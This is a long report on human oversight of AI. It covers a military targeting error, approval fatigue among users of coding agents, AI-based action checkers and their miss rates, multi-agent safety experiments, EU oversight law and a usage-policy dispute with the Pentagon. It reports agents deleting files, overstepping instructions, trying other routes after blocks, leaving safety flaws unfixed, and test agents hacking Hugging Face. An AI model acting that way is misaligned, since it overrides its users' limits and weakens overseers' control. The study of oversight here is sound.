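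Such a tool could have caught the Minab error if it had checked the 2019 note, recent images or the school's website. If it had checked only the main database, it would have repeated the mistake. It would also need to avoid too many false alarms, since commanders who had ignored warnings for the sake of speed might ignore these too. Some staff had already assumed that Maven did these checks, and a recheck that missed an outdated entry could make them more confident in that entry. Central Command could measure this risk by planting records of known civilian buildings among its proposed targets and counting how many the software and the reviewers each catch.

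The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than it has rebuilt its human checks. In March, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official, permanent programme and pressed every branch of the military to adopt it by September. In August, The Intercept (2026) reported that Central Command still had one civilian-harm officer. Officials there expected the backlog to take years to clear, and cases from earlier strikes in Yemen were still unfinished.

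### The unpublished report

Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said at a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". So far the public cannot tell which commander that would be. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, but Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, had ordered the investigation. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the deeper intelligence review that normally follows such a mistake.

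Congress has tried to get the findings. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cited reports that investigators had submitted their work in April, and asked for the full report and a public version by 20 July. Senator Kaine asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what happens to those doubts afterwards. A draft defence bill in the Senate would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Nearly three weeks after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, noted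 that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike.

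## Approving the actions of AI agents

The officers who approved targets for the war on Iran had days to review more than 1,000. An office worker or programmer who uses an AI agent can get hundreds of approval requests in one working session. Each request matters far less than a missile strike, and nearly all are harmless, but the person has to answer them while doing their own job. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

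### What the approver sees

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a company's website. The agent reads files, edits some of them, installs other people's code and runs tests. In the traditional set-up, it stops before any action that could change something, shows the programmer the proposed command, and waits. The programmer can approve the command, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about such commands again. An office worker whose agent handles invoices might get a similar question before the agent emails a customer.

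An AI agent's approval request shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming people's files, gives the example of a request to run a short script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises any code hidden in the script. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval for everything, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session.

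Checking the finished work does not fill this gap, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the program it was asked to write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance.

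Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were not more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use might lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them, so a mistaken approval may be hard to trace.

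### Why attention fades

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software workers and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved them by default and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

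Engineers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to requests after seeing many harmless ones. Unlike automation bias, it can affect people who don't trust the machine. In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the controls and an operator watched it. The operator still had to notice when something went wrong and then take over. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without use. Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings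 does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that the plant's owners had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then expected the operator to judge those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She added that the first monitors were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations would not have.

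A person who approves an AI agent's actions is in a slightly better position than a pilot. An aircraft in flight cannot stop while the pilot works out what is wrong, but most agents can pause without much harm. However, people use agents to save time, so they have a reason not to pause them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, summing up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They accept that agents need human oversight, since no test before release can cover everything a flexible system might do. But they argue that users must monitor the agent while pursuing a goal, and that plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Under that load, people fall back on quick judgments, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. The more work they hand over, the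 less they practise the skills they need to spot mistakes, and beginners may never acquire those skills.

Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers who count approvals as successes may end up building agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make oversight even harder.

The figures below support the claim about attention well. The claim about lasting loss of skill has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. The feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves call potential, is a reasonable prediction. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user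 to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed published figures come from users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in 1,000 were harmful. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole.

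Planting mistakes, as suggested for checking recruiters, is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may guard their own files more carefully.

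Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong.

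That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for stepping in were mostly about getting the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). In Wu's survey, 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more requests without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate.

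Anthropic's data cover only its own customers, and the company used Claude to classify what they were doing. Anthropic also sells the product and gains when people let it run longer. The two surveys are independent of any AI company, but they rely on volunteers describing their own habits.

### The chance that a harmful action gets through

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 1,000 of them is harmful, and the person who must approve each action catches half of the harmful ones. The chance that any given action is harmful and gets through is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

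1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 ≈ 9.5% in a day, and

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^4,000 ≈ 86% in 20 working days.

The table repeats the calculation for other catch rates, including those Anthropic measured for its testers and for an automatic check on the same commands.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Chance that one gets through in a day | Chance in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 98% |
| 13.6% (paid testers) | 15.9% | 97% |
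| 50% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 89% (automatic check) | 2.2% | 36% |

A reviewer who gets about 200 requests a day, of which about one in 1,000 is harmful, would see a harmful request once every five days on average. To keep the risk of approving at least one harmful request over 20 days down to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 98.7% of them. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

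The calculation assumes that harmful actions occur independently, but an agent that misunderstands a task may take several in a row. At the same average rate, they would then occur on fewer days, with more on each of those days. Harmful actions also range in severity from overwriting a draft to deleting a customer database.

### Fewer requests and tighter limits

One remedy is to ask reviewers to approve fewer, more important actions. Suppose software sorts the agent's 200 daily actions and sends the reviewer only 10, including 90% of the harmful ones. With more time for each, the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions among them. Of the roughly four harmful actions that occur in 20 days, the sorting misses 0.4 on average and the reviewer misses another 0.36, so the chance that at least one gets through falls from 86% to about 53%. Better sorting would then help about as much as better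 reviewing.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this some support. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The survey cannot show whether inspecting changes made developers more careful or whether they were already more careful.

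Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote standing rules stopped fewer actions that went beyond the agent's instructions than those who approved each action or left the decision to an AI model. The rule writers mostly chose "ask", so the requests came back to them, and they then approved most of the excessive actions.

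A list of actions that software never approves automatically requires less effort from the user. Many people already have such limits in mind. In the Salerno survey, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Claude Code's automatic mode never approves sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so must leave that mode or run the command themselves. But the same ordinary command can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, while uploading it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic added a check on the destination.

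Limits on access work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that works on a copy of the files, with no password for the customer database, cannot destroy the original files or read the database. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 200 actions a day, that would be about eight in a five-day week, few enough for a person to read each one properly. Mistakes in the other actions can be undone only if somebody notices them, and restoring a backup does not reverse a data leak.

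### A second check by another AI

Since August, Claude Code has by default handed most approvals on individual and team subscriptions to a separate AI model. This model allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval. The checking model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

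This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), almost the same as the check alone. This result applies to people clicking through requests in a test, not to an engineer examining one change to an important system.

The check was less reliable on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the early version missed 17% of them. Usually the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review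 major changes to such systems themselves.

The second check may also not be fully independent, because the checking model and the agent both come from Anthropic and could share blind spots, much as the reviewers of the Minab target shared a database. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, helped look for such weaknesses with simulated attacks, and the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. Under this arrangement, the person no longer decides on most actions, and the provider sets the default rules, although customers can change many of them.

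### Rotating and testing the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, having people alternate between supervising agents and doing the work themselves, and inserting known errors for reviewers to find. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators of industrial plants control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues also want a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval. The programmer in the example does benefit, because refusing a request delays fixing the website.

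Planted errors are the easiest of these to justify because Anthropic's experiment showed how much they can reveal, although employers could also use the data to monitor employees for other purposes. Rotation has less direct support. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% during a session, which suggests that shorter sessions would help, but even fresh testers missed more than four in five.

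Reviewers also need to know whether their work has any effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. They liked a redesigned screen that let them choose which conversations to review and share findings with one another, but they were still unsure whether their work had an effect. The lecturer had fed their comments back to the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues argue that approval given as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

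### Supervising teams of agents

Approving each action becomes less practical when many agents work at once, and an organisation may not know what its agents are doing. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own test agents had carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

How a team divides responsibility may be part of the answer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

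Programs written by teams of agents missed more cases than those written by single agents. With the most capable model in the study, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they found a danger to patients they were less likely to fix it, often because it was outside their assigned part. This resembles the risk, in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

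The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to write a safety document for the whole team. Across the models, naming a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team, and adding the document brought the gain to about 32 points. The lead alone worked unevenly on some models. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and using both the lead and the document closed most of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks they had designed to force a conflict between safety and business goals.

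The safety lead in these experiments was itself an AI agent, so appointing one does not give a person any more control. It also does not determine how many missed cases a hospital should accept to save money. The agents decided that themselves in the experiment, but a hospital could set the limit before they started work.

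## European law that requires human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. It divides the duty between a system's provider and its deployer. Neither has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Meanwhile, people can rely on an older right against fully automated decisions, which the EU's highest court has widened.

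### What the provider must build in

The current wording of the Act, given in the European Commission's online guide page *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the Act does not treat a reviewer as a substitute for a sound system.

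Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of a program that reads medical scans might build in a warning for patients whose scans it reads badly, and tell hospitals to have a second radiologist read those scans.

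Article 14 then lists what the overseers must be able to do. Most of these abilities proved difficult in the earlier cases.

| Overseers must be able to | Difficulty in an earlier case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning before anyone evaluated it independently |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse after wrong advice |
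| Interpret the output correctly | Some recruiters and loan officers misread the display explaining the AI's grades |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Centrelink officers could not use evidence that recipients had already sent in |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | Paid testers refused only 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands |

Article 14's clause on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system, but overseers who are aware of it can still give in to it, and a warning in the manual might be enough to comply. The article requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch or how much time each case should get. The Pentagon's directive similarly does not define "appropriate" human judgment.

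The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because, as the Minab strike showed, extra reviewers add little when they do not check independently. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which have the most obvious uses for the technology, need not follow the rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

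### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's guide, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Gaube and colleagues said that reviewers need information, skill, time and authority. The Act covers all of these except time, which a regulator could demand only as a form of "support".

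Deployers must also monitor the system as a whole. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use. They must tell employees before using such a system on them, and tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed areas makes or helps make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register. Australia lacked a rule like the duty to suspend while evidence against Robodebt accumulated, although the Act would probably not count a fixed formula like Robodebt's as AI.

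Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to detect discrimination. An auditor would need about 1,200 choices between a man and a woman to detect a preference as small as the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A company that makes 100 such choices a month and deletes its logs after six months would have at most about 600 to examine.

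According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, company teams preparing for the duty to assign overseers point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but a regulator would also need to know whether that person has the training and authority to do it.

### Article 22 and the credit-score ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest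 the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. A German case tested a version of this. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

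If the courts had accepted this, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because its score would not have counted as a decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. Its judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), holds that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Credit scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court must decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

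Under this ruling, a customer keeps the protection even if someone at the bank nominally approves the decision. The protection depends on how far the score determines the outcome. The best evidence of that is a pattern across many loan applications, which a single customer cannot see.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier in October 2026 to prove that a SCHUFA credit score was decisive. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had ordered it to reveal the weights. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the federal court overturned that order because nobody had established that the scores had harmed the four, but it agreed that SCHUFA's explanations had been inadequate. The case went back to Dresden. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that a claimant need only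 show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. The court will then presume that the score was decisive.

Under a German law that applies from 20 November 2026, people no longer have to show harm before getting an explanation. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, adds that people have a right to human review when a score is decisive for a contract.

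The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. In February, AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the plan would replace a general ban on fully automated decisions with looser rules. By March, member states' governments were discussing a draft that appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

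### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices.

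The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were ready. The standards turn a phrase like "effectively overseen" into something that an engineer can build and an inspector can check. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

The amendment also clarifies that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards with no additional obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 14. The exemption is limited in practice because providers update AI products often, but it gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

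The original Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must only "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The EU says the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small companies. When Article 26 begins to apply, it will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Some critics think the EU has changed too little. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. Other critics fear a loss of protection, as AK Europa does about the data protection plan. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, because most transparency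 duties apply from 2 August 2026 and a ban on AI-made intimate deepfakes from 2 December 2026.

The missing standards are a good reason to delay Article 14, which sets design requirements, but a weaker reason to delay much of Article 26. Without a technical standard, a bank can still name a competent overseer, keep logs and tell customers about a system, though its overseers depend on the provider's instructions.

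### Green's case against oversight rules

The European rules are based on the assumption that people can oversee AI if they have the right tools and training. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven specify that human input should be "meaningful". He found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all of them.

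His examples come mainly from policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Another weakness is that the right to request human review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and only after the decision has hurt them.

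Green also criticises the idea that frequent overrides show real oversight. Some regulators warn in their guidance that if reviewers almost always agree with an algorithm, the decisions should count as fully automated. Suppose an AI gets 95% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a manager tells staff to override 5% of them to prove their independence. If staff pick the cases no better than chance, they correct 25 errors and reverse 475 correct decisions, so errors rise from 500 to 950. To keep errors from rising, at least half of the overrides must be right, so staff would have to find a group of cases in which the AI errs at least ten times as often as usual.

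Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

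Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although senior police had chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would be unacceptable even if a person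 reviewed its decisions.

This proposal would have strengthened the checks in both welfare cases. Robodebt's critics could have challenged the claim that it needed no new law, and Amsterdam's elected councillors would have had a say before the pilot. But a majority can approve a system that is unfair to a minority, and an agency may go on making biased decisions by hand while it waits for approval. The proposal also covers only government, not private banks or employers.

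Green's evidence is strongest where reviewers seldom learn the right answer. The Swedish radiologists, who worked with a tested program and clear feedback, did well. Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, though he says it is an open question by how much, and he doubts they could remove the problem.

### A duty, a record and someone to hold to account

Oversight rules can be defended even if reviewers catch few errors. A legal duty gives a regulator something to enforce, logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened, and a named overseer gives an applicant someone to ask. Article 26 places its duties on the organisation, so a company that appoints an untrained reviewer breaks the law itself. This partly answers Green's worry about junior staff taking the blame. But a log showing that an employee approved a bad decision could still be used against that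 employee, so investigators would also need to know how much time and authority the person had.

This defence works only if somebody enforces the duty. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is an early test, although it requires audits and not human oversight. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

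For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used the kind of software it covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters' involvement put their software outside the rules. Employers make that judgment themselves, and an outsider cannot check it from a website. The CJEU's ruling leaves companies less room to decide for themselves that the rules don't apply, because a court can look at how lenders actually use a score.

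In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of its law on hiring software. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, so European regulators will need to inspect companies without waiting for complaints.

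Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. British regulators can already fine or ban a named senior manager at a bank who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Holding senior managers accountable has a clear advantage over relying on a reviewer, because a senior manager can withdraw a system, hire more staff or pay for an audit, while the employee who approves individual loans usually cannot.

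Accountability of this kind works mostly after harm has occurred and depends on someone discovering it, so a manager who expects never to be caught has little reason to be careful. The AI Act already leans towards this approach for banks, since a bank fulfils its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the financial rules on internal governance. Those rules exist largely to keep banks financially sound, and a sound bank can still discriminate in its lending.

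### Testing oversight before relying on it

A regulator could also require evidence that the reviewers do their job well. A 2025 position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would look for a stop button, a manual and a training certificate, while an experiment would give real reviewers cases with known answers.

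Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of its decisions, and its provider says that reviewers catch 60% of them. To measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points, testers need about 92 errors. Collecting those from real use would take about 9,200 decisions, so it is quicker to plant them. Testers must also check how often reviewers override correct decisions, because at these rates review introduces more errors than it removes once the false-override rate passes 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 0.6%, reviewers would have to handle about 500 correct decisions without wrongly overriding any.

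Such a test would still make reviewers look better than they are. With 92 errors among 592 cases, mistakes would be about 15 times as common as in real work, and people probably stay more alert when they find errors often. Spreading the same errors through normal work at a realistic rate would take thousands of cases, which a large bank handles easily but a small employer may not see in years. Providers could run the test for their smaller customers, though each customer would still have to give its own reviewers similar training and time. The missing European standards could specify tests like these, or they could require only the checklist.

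## Anthropic's usage policy and the Pentagon

European law divides the duty of oversight between the company that builds an AI system and the organisation that uses it. A provider can also set contractual limits on what customers do with its AI, through a written usage policy. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of these limits for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. One court found this unlawful, another upheld part of it under a different law, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

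### How a usage policy binds customers

A customer who signs up for an AI service promises to follow the usage policy. If the customer breaks that promise, the provider can suspend the account, end the contract or sue. The policy can forbid legal uses, much as a landlord can forbid smoking. But the provider has to find out about a breach before it can act.

On its ordinary commercial service, Anthropic has two layers of protection besides its usage policy. It trains Claude to refuse some requests, and automatic safeguards look for harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. Judge Rita Lin describes all three layers in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main public record of the dispute. She found that protection was much weaker on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Software gives each Claude Gov prompt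 a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed the model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. Lin wrote that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" for the Pentagon. If an officer had used Claude Gov for something the policy banned, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, had a similar problem in 2025. In May it announced that a review had found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms. In August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then ordered a second review, and in September its president,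 Brad Smith, said the company had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so its reviewers did not open the unit's files. They looked at the company's own business records, and Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information Microsoft could not get. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands by the time the services ended.

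| Service | What the provider could see | What the provider could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's commercial service | Use that automatic safeguards flag as harmful | Single requests, or the whole account |
| Claude Gov | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | Nothing already installed, though it could withhold new versions |
| Microsoft's cloud for the Israeli unit | Its own business records, but not the stored files | The storage and AI services |

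Microsoft could stop the use once it knew about it because the services ran on its own computers, but Anthropic could not have done even that on the Pentagon's systems.

### The demand for all lawful uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to US$200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

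In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's two exceptions now conflicted with a general policy.

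Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to either rule. Then, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

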